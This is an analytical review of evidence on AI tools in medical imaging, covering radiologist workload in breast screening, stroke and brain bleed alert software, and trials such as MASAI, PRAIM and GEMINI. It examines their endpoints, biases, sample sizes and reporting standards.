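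The programme screened 247,122 women in 2024. At one minute per reading, two readings per woman take about 8,200 hours, or 6.5 person-years if a radiologist works seven hours a day for 180 days a year. The 16 breast centres have about 71 radiologist posts, so reading takes 9% of their radiologists' time. They spend most of the rest on other work, such as examining women with symptoms. If AI replaced one of the two readers, it would save 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total time.

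Screening also creates work after the reading. The researchers allowed 60 minutes of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled. The table below combines their figures to show what happens if AI replaces one reader and the recall rate either stays at 3.2% or rises to 5.5%.

| Person-years per year | Two radiologists, 3.2% recalled | One radiologist and AI, 3.2% recalled | One radiologist and AI, 5.5% recalled |
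|---|---|---|---|
| First readings | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Consensus meetings | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Assessing recalled women | 6.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| Total | 15.7 | 12.5 | 17.0 |

At the higher recall rate, the programme would need more radiologist time with AI than without it. Replacing a reader saves one minute per woman and each extra recall takes 60 minutes, so one extra recall for every 60 women cancels the saving. That corresponds to a recall rate of about 4.9%. Using the radiologists' measured average reading time of 41 seconds, the saving would vanish at about 4.3%.

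Extra disagreements also take time, as they did in the AIMS studies of Google's software. In the Norwegian model, raising the share of mammograms that go to a consensus meeting from 7.2% to 10% would add about 1.1 person-years of work, a third of the time saved.

A rise in the recall rate to 5.5% is a pessimistic case. Hovda and colleagues note that prospective studies have found either no change in recalls or a modest increase. If recalls stay level, the 3.3 person-years saved would cover about 4,100 more assessments of recalled women, roughly 50% more than the programme does now. Whether any woman is diagnosed sooner depends on whether managers use the time for assessments and whether a shortage of radiologists is what delays them. The gain would also vary by centre, since reading took between 5% and 21% of radiologists' time.

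In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the start of recruitment to the EDITH trial but warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to shorten patients' waits.

### Stroke, where minutes matter

The case for faster reading is strongest in emergency care. In one kind of stroke, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors can remove it with a device passed up through an artery in the groin. This treatment, called thrombectomy, works less well the longer it is delayed. In a typical American hospital, it starts about 100 minutes after the patient arrives, so starting ten minutes sooner would cut that delay by about 10%.

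Besides reordering the reading list, the alert goes straight to the stroke team's phones, so the team can begin to prepare while the radiologist is still reading the scan.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of such alerts at four Houston hospitals. All four began without the alerts and switched them on one after another, about six weeks apart, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design helps separate the effect of the software from the steady improvement that stroke teams make anyway. The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy.

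After adjustment for age, sex and severity, thrombectomy began 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). Nearly all of the gain came between the CT scan and the start of the thrombectomy, when an alert from the scan could help. The time to a clot-dissolving injection, which some patients have first, did not change significantly.

Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly account for, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation. The patients treated with the alerts had somewhat healthier brain scans on arrival, and fewer of them had a blockage of the internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death. After 90 days, 42% of them could live independently, compared with 32% of patients treated without the alerts. In a trial this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

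The trial also cannot show that image analysis produced the time saving. The hospitals switched on the alerts together with an app that let the whole team see the scan and message one another. Staff also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded, which may have made them faster. This hardly matters to a hospital buying the complete package, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the effect of faster reading alone, because a messaging app without AI might have saved much of the same time.

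Studies that compare the period before an AI tool with the period after it are weaker, but they help to show where the time goes:

- In Catalonia, Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *CATalyze-AI*, studied 265 patients whom two local hospitals transferred to a stroke centre. The time from arrival to the request for an ambulance, which the software was meant to shorten, hardly changed. Yet patients who had a thrombectomy reached it 31 minutes sooner. The local hospitals had begun to do many more scans of the arteries, from 28% of patients to 81%, so the stroke centre repeated fewer scans. Disability after 90 days was the same in both periods.
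- In western Sweden, Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, found that the median time from CT to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 among 970 patients. Most of the gain was at the smaller hospitals that refer patients onward. At the main stroke centre, the software made no significant difference overall. Patients' recovery did not differ significantly between the periods.
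- *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* describes a tool that cut the average time to a radiology report from 31 minutes to 22. The time to treatment did not change, and patients' stroke symptoms at discharge were milder before the tool than after it.

In the last of these studies, as in LungIMPACT, reports came faster but treatment did not, though here the times were measured in minutes. The other two saved time in ways that had little to do with reading speed, by avoiding a repeat scan and perhaps by giving small hospitals access to a distant specialist. In Sweden, the app let the on-call neurologist see scans from any hospital in the region.

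Saving 10 to 30 minutes should help some patients, because there is good evidence that earlier thrombectomy leads to less disability. The linked-evidence argument is stronger here than in lung cancer because researchers have measured how treatment delay affects disability. No study above was large enough to confirm the benefit directly.

### Brain bleeds

Software can finish checking a scan for bleeding inside the skull long before a radiologist does. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports an average of 12 minutes for the AI and 71 minutes for the radiologists, among 375 emergency patients. The 59-minute difference saves time only if somebody acts on the alert before the radiologist's report arrives.

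*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* compares death rates before and after a trauma centre introduced detection software. Among 587 patients with a brain bleed, 27.7% died within 30 days in the earlier period and 17.5% in the later one, and the gap was similar at 120 days. If the software caused the whole fall, it saved about one patient in ten and would be one of the most effective tools in emergency medicine.

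It is hard to credit the alerts with the improvement on this evidence. The researchers compared 2017 with 2019, and surgery, intensive care or the mix of patients could have changed in between. They used stroke and heart attack patients from the same periods as control groups, which helps rule out a general improvement at the hospital but not better care for bleeds in particular. Crediting the alerts would require evidence that patients with bleeds reached surgery or blood-pressure treatment sooner, by enough to affect their outcomes.

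*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes one hospital where the average stay for patients with brain bleeds fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after it adopted triage software, and another where time in the emergency department fell from 471 minutes to 425. Both are also before-and-after figures. Shorter stays free beds, but stays can shorten for several reasons, including patients dying sooner.

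### What a hospital would need to measure

Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide radiology into nine stages, from ordering a scan to follow-up. They found that AI research concentrates on image analysis and reporting, and that far less of it covers stages such as scheduling and follow-up, where many of the delays in lung cancer care arise.

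A hospital can fill that gap for itself by recording a date and time for every step, before and after it introduces the software. For a chest X-ray these would be:

- the X-ray, and the moment when a person first looks at it
- the finished report, and the moment when the patient learns the result
- the request for a CT, the CT itself and its report
- the first clinic appointment, the biopsy and the team meeting
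- the diagnosis and the start of treatment.

Before buying a tool, managers could use the first set of timings to calculate the most time that faster reading could save. If reports take two days out of 46, a tool that only speeds up reports is a poor purchase, and spending the money on more CT appointments would probably help more. For an emergency department whose scans wait an hour for a reader, the tool might be the better purchase.

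Besides department-wide medians, the hospital should record separate waits for flagged scans, unflagged scans, and patients whose disease the software missed, since triage makes those patients wait longer. It should also report the longest tenth of waits, which a median does not show, and measure waits from the time of the scan rather than from the start of the radiologist's session, as in the Changi study. Managers also need to count the hours that staff spend on reviews, arbitration and extra recalls.

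Stroke teams are always trying to get faster, so a before-and-after comparison can credit the software with improvements that came from other changes. Switching the tool on for randomly chosen days, as in LungIMPACT, avoids this, but if scans wait longer than a day, the two groups will share a backlog. Using randomly chosen weeks would reduce the overlap. The hospital should keep its other arrangements the same during the test, or make any changes in both groups, so that it can separate the effect of the software from that of extra CT slots, for example.

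A single hospital can learn within months whether the report, the CT and the referral come sooner, but it will rarely have enough cases to show that lung cancer is diagnosed sooner. About 0.6% of the X-rays in LungIMPACT led to a lung cancer diagnosis. The investigators wanted 530 cancers to detect a ten-day saving, which would take nearly 90,000 X-rays, and the Nottingham trust contributed about 14,000 during the whole trial. Hospitals would have to pool their timings to show earlier diagnosis, and they could do so only if they had all recorded the same steps.

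## What trials show about detection, interval cancers and deaths

Hospitals that pool their timings can learn whether faster reading leads to earlier diagnosis, but not whether it improves survival. Researchers have come closest to finding out whether patients live longer in breast screening. In Sweden, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, then counted the cancers that appeared over the next two years.

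### Five ways to measure the effect

An endpoint is the result on which a trial compares its groups. Breast screening researchers mostly use five, and the ones they can measure soonest are the least directly related to patients' health.

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and researchers know it within months. A higher rate can mean that readers found dangerous tumours sooner, but also that they found harmless ones or that one group of women had more cancer than the other. The rate doesn't count cancers that the readers missed.

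A programme can cut its recall rate by missing cancers, so researchers usually report the rate alongside the share of recalled women who have cancer.

Counting interval cancers means waiting until the next screen is due, 18 months to three years later depending on the country. These cancers usually have a worse outlook than those found at screening, so *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* treats their rate as a central indicator of whether screening works. But better reading can prevent only some of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that readers had plainly missed eight (17%), that another ten showed faint but significant signs, and that 19 (41%) showed no signs. Interval cancers can't be used to measure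 overdiagnosis, because a harmless tumour that nobody finds never causes symptoms.

The number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened is a more useful measure of stage at diagnosis than the share of cancers that are advanced, which can mislead. In the Swedish trial, 22% of the cancers found at screening with AI were at stage 2 or higher, compared with 29% without it. But the number of these advanced cancers was almost the same, 73 with AI and 76 without. The share fell because screening with AI found many more small cancers.

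Finding more early cancers also may not reduce advanced ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not lower the rate of advanced cancer.

Screening aims to reduce deaths from breast cancer, but trials need many years and a very large number of women to measure that effect.

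### How researchers set up the comparison

Randomising individual women gives the fairest groups. In the Swedish trial, a computer assigned each mammogram to a group after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. But the same radiologists read for both groups. Any who learned from the software's marks might also have read mammograms in the group without AI better, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

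Randomising days, as in LungIMPACT and the British EDITH trial, lets a whole department use one method at a time. People who attend on the same day may resemble each other, for example because a mobile unit is visiting one district, so these trials need more participants. Randomising sites, as in the Houston stroke trial, avoids mixing the two methods in one building, but a trial with only a few sites can't easily separate the software's effect from other differences between the sites.

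In paired reading, AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, so each woman is her own comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this design in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study. The radiologists could not see the AI's result, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Such studies need fewer women, but because every reading affects the same woman's care, researchers can't tell which method would have led to fewer interval cancers or deaths. They also can't observe automation bias in radiologists who never see the AI's result.

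Before-and-after comparisons, like those of the stroke tools, are cheap and reflect ordinary practice, but other changes can distort them.

Most published studies are simulations on stored mammograms, which tend to undercount the cancers that only the AI would have flagged. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations, and found that reading with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as double reading (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). The undercount may partly explain that result. Simulations can also overstate gains. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's software flagged 25% of interval cancers on old British mammograms, but human arbitrators in the related AIMS study dismissed most flags like these.

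### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women opted out.

In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Two radiologists also read any mammogram the software failed to score.

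For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the image themselves. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the radiologists the risk score, hoping that a low score would reduce false alarms and a high score would make them search harder. The design tried to benefit from readers' tendency to follow the AI.

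The team reported the results in three papers. The 2023 paper reported a safety check on the first 80,033 women, and the investigators could have halted the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered the detected cancers in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

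| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

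Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. About 92% of the women in the AI group had a single reader, a higher share than the 44% suggests because the total also includes readings at consensus meetings.

The triage worked largely because most of the cancers were among the mammograms the software scored highest. In the 2023 analysis, the 490 mammograms in the top 1% contained 136 of the 244 cancers found with AI. The 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 contained six, or about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms.

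Cancer detection rose by 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Reading with AI detected 76 more cancers and led to 83 more recalls, or about one extra recall for each extra cancer detected. In the 2007 study of older detection software, there were about 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

Nearly half of the gain came late in the trial. The AI group had 41 more cancers detected than the standard group among the first 80,000 women, and 35 more among the last 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps coming to trust it. A change of this size between the two periods could also be due to chance.

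### What the interval cancer result shows

The trial mainly tested whether women would have more interval cancers when most mammograms had only one human reader. Before it began, the investigators decided to accept at most 20% more than with double reading. This margin is a judgement about how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in exchange for so much less reading.

The AI group had 0.88 times the interval cancer rate of the standard group (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. The interval also includes 1.00, so the data are compatible with no difference. Standard reading would leave about 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, and with AI there could plausibly be from 62 fewer to 32 more.

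The trial only just met the margin. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21, and the trial would have missed the margin.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", lists "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the findings. The trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but this does not establish that AI caused the reduction. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if AI made no difference, about four trials in ten would still produce a gap at least this large.

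*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites the same 12% reduction in interval cancers but adds that it was not significant. Allegretto's press article, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reverses the direction of the change in its headline, and one of its tables gives the raw counts of invasive interval cancers, 89 and 75, as rates per 1,000 women.

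The higher sensitivity is firmer evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless tumours would raise it too.

All of this evidence comes from a single trial. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that it used one make of mammography machine and one AI product and covered one round of screening, among other limits (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, so a programme with newer staff might not get the same result from single reading. Ciurescu and colleagues list a randomised trial in a second health system among the priorities for the next decade.

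### Gains in studies without randomisation

PRAIM, a German study, was much larger, with 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists could choose between the AI viewer and their ordinary software for each mammogram. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI viewer.

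The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose which software to use. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that made consensus meetings easier. This left the control group with a larger share of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues call this severe selection bias and had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of being in either group, based on who read them and whether they had the tag.

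The weighting increased the gain in detection with AI from about 8% (6.4 per 1,000 with AI against 6.0 without) to 17.6% (6.7 against 5.7). It also changed the recall rate from higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) to slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3).

Some correction was clearly necessary, and the result held up when the researchers tried other methods. They also ran the model on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and it estimated a difference of 0.8%, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Still, more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical model.

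In PRAIM, radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the AI's alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The count of 204 doesn't depend on comparing groups. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but another radiologist also read each woman's mammogram and might have caught some of them.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened in the Copenhagen region before the programme adopted AI with 58,246 screened afterwards. As in MASAI, the software decided which mammograms needed only one reader. Readings fell by 33.5%, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46% of women, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000.

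The median time since the previous screen was 845 days in the group screened before AI and 993 days in the group screened with it, which is 17.5% longer. Detection rose by 18%. If the number of detectable cancers grows in proportion to the time between screens, the longer gap could explain the entire gain.

That probably understates the software's effect. Cancers do not build up quite so steadily. A longer wait should also produce larger tumours, but the share of invasive cancers no bigger than 1 cm rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. Nor would a longer wait explain the fall in recalls. Still, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the longer wait.

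The Danish follow-up was also short, at 180 days. The radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald warned in an editorial that this is too short to count missed cancers and that higher detection may not lead to fewer interval cancers, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

The British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of unequal groups because all 10,889 women, from the Aberdeen area, had the usual double reading. The readers saw the AI's result only when it recommended a recall and they had not, which happened for 1,345 women. After reviewing these cases again, staff recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

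The 10.4% gain in cancers detected comes from using AI as an extra check on top of full double reading, so AI could only add to the cancers found. In live use, this check raised recalls by 11.3% and workload by 6%. The headline workload saving of up to 31%, with recalls about level, comes from a simulation in which AI also replaced the second reader for many women. With only 11 extra cancers, the true gain in detection could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. GEMINI also left out the roughly one woman in ten whose mammograms the software could not read, so the gain over a whole programme would be smaller.

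Hernström and colleagues report that paired studies in Sweden and Hungary found smaller increases of 4% to 5%. They think the increase in MASAI may have been larger because its radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading.

### Whether the extra cancers are ones that matter

Low-grade DCIS and slow-growing invasive cancers raise the most concern about overdiagnosis. The table gives cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI.

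| | All cancers | Invasive | In situ | Share of the extra cancers that were in situ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 4.1 and 5.1 | 0.9 and 1.3 | 30% |
| PRAIM, weighted | 5.7 and 6.7 | 4.8 and 5.2 | 0.8 and 1.4 | About 60% |
| Danish programme | 7.0 and 8.2 | 5.9 and 6.6 | 1.1 and 1.7 | 49% |
| GEMINI | 9.7 and 10.7 | 7.6 and 8.3 | 2.1 and 2.5 | 36% |

In every study, in situ cancers made up a larger share of the extra cancers than of the cancers found without AI. The most worrying case is PRAIM, where in situ cancers rose by 67.6% and invasive cancers by only 7.8%, a rise that could be due to chance. The lowest-grade invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly, rose by 30%, while the highest-grade ones fell by 29%. The software may have steered radiologists towards slower-growing tumours, or the weighting may have left some difference between the groups.

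MASAI's results are more reassuring. None of its extra DCIS cases were low-grade, and 12 of the 21 were high-grade. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Radiologists also found fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI than without it (31 against 40), although that difference could be due to chance.

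Adding the interval cancers gives a better test. The two groups were assigned at random, so, as in EDITH, any cancers that AI only detected earlier should be offset by fewer cancers later. The next table combines the counts from the 2025 and 2026 papers. Luminal A is the invasive subtype with the best outlook.

| | Found at screening, with AI and without | Found between screens, with AI and without | Total, with AI and without |
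|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, more aggressive subtypes | 98 and 77 | 43 and 59 | 141 and 136 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 and 140 | 32 and 30 | 204 and 170 |
| In situ | 68 and 45 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 |
| All | 338 and 262 | 82 and 93 | 420 and 355 |

Radiologists using AI found 21 more cancers of aggressive subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared between screens, so the totals with and without AI were nearly the same. This is the pattern one would hope to see, but the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present the comparison of interval cancer types as descriptive only.

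The other types account for 60 of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group, and nothing had offset them after two years. Slow-growing tumours would be more likely to turn up at the next screen than between screens, so this is not yet evidence of overdiagnosis, but it does not rule it out. In the worst case, where none of the 65 would ever have caused harm, excluding them would reduce the sensitivity of AI-supported reading from 80.5% to 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for double reading.

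Allegretto reports that Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, when the standard group may catch up, and the number of advanced cancers over the longer term. Sánchez notes that none of the three papers had overdiagnosis or deaths as an endpoint.

### Why a trial of deaths would need millions of women

For rare events, a standard approximation for the number of women needed in each group is:

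n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with AI. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level.

The first two rows below use MASAI's results. The third needs two assumptions, which are only illustrative:

- Five women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer within ten years, as in the earlier estimate of 1.2 million women per group.
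- One in ten of the extra cancers found with AI would have killed the woman, and earlier treatment saves her.

MASAI found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, so one round of screening with AI would prevent 0.14 deaths per 1,000. That is about one death in 36, fewer than the one in 20 assumed in the earlier estimate.

| Endpoint | Rate per 1,000, without and with AI | Women needed in each group | Follow-up |
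|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 and 6.4 | About 45,000 | Months |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 and 1.55 | About 590,000 | Two years |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 5.00 and 4.86 | About 3.9 million | Ten years |

MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, enough to show a rise in detection but less than a tenth of the number needed to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers. On the same assumptions, AI would have prevented about seven deaths in MASAI, while chance would typically make the number of deaths in the two groups differ by about 23. A programme that screens a million women a year would take almost eight years to enrol the 7.8 million women needed for a trial of deaths, and another ten to follow the last of them.

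The required sample size is sensitive to the assumptions. If women had AI-supported reading at five successive screens and the benefits added up, about 150,000 women in each group might be enough. But the programme would have to keep half of the women on the old method for a decade, and many of the deaths prevented by the later screens would otherwise have occurred after the ten years. The software would also change. Vara's product had ten updates during the 20 months of PRAIM, three of which replaced the AI models.

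### Trials under way and results from late 2026

The British EDITH trial, which is now recruiting, should have about 220,000 women in each of its three arms. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a fall in interval cancers of about 19% between two arms, assuming Sweden's interval cancer rate. Britain's longer gap between screens gives interval cancers more time to appear, which should let the researchers detect a somewhat smaller fall. However, the trial randomises days instead of women, which makes small falls harder to detect.

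PRISM, a randomised trial led by University of California researchers at academic medical centres in several US states, compares a radiologist reading alone with a radiologist supported by AI. As with the older detection software, there is no second reader to replace, so any benefit has to come from finding more cancers or recalling fewer healthy women. In September 2026, Ciurescu and colleagues could still identify only one randomised trial that had shown higher detection, MASAI.

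The most relevant result at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) annual meeting in late November and early December 2026 came from ScreenTrustMRI, which *The Lancet* also published. The researchers used AI to pick out women whose mammograms were clear but whose risk of breast cancer was high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. Using AI this way adds scans and does not speed up reading. As with the high-risk women in AuntMinnie's report, a gain in early detection might not mean fewer advanced cancers.

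Another presentation concerned software that tells radiologists how reliable its reading of each mammogram is, in the hope of reducing automation bias. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. That predictive value is lower than the 99.5% that would result from clearing every woman in ordinary screening, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a real programme would see. These accuracy figures come from a much earlier stage of research than a trial that follows women over time.

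### What the reporting standards require

Journals and researchers have agreed checklists of what a paper on medical AI should disclose. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Under it, researchers should name the software version, describe the skills users needed, and explain how they handled poor or missing images and how the software's output contributed to decisions. They should also report any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors, or justify not having done one.

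DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, usually small studies of AI in live clinical use. It recommends more detailed reporting on the people involved, including how often users departed from the software's advice and why, what changed in the workflow, and any malfunctions or wrong recommendations, along with any harm to patients. STARD-AI (2025) covers accuracy studies. It builds on an older checklist that requires a reason for the chosen threshold and a table of test results against the true diagnoses, from which a reader can count missed cases and false alarms. STARD-AI expands the reporting on where the data came from and whether the system performs worse for some groups of patients.

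The MASAI papers cover many of the CONSORT-AI items. They name the software version, describe who saw which output and when, and report that 342 women in the AI group received standard reading because the software failed. The analysis of errors is still to come. Lång told AuntMinnie that her team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms.

De Vries and colleagues report that an IT fault in GEMINI kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. They checked that detection and recall rates were similar in the women affected, which a reader would need to know before trusting the rest of the results.

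The CONSORT-AI reporting guideline has no item on staff time. Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not measure hours. They estimated that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work among the first 80,000 women, assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour with or without the software.
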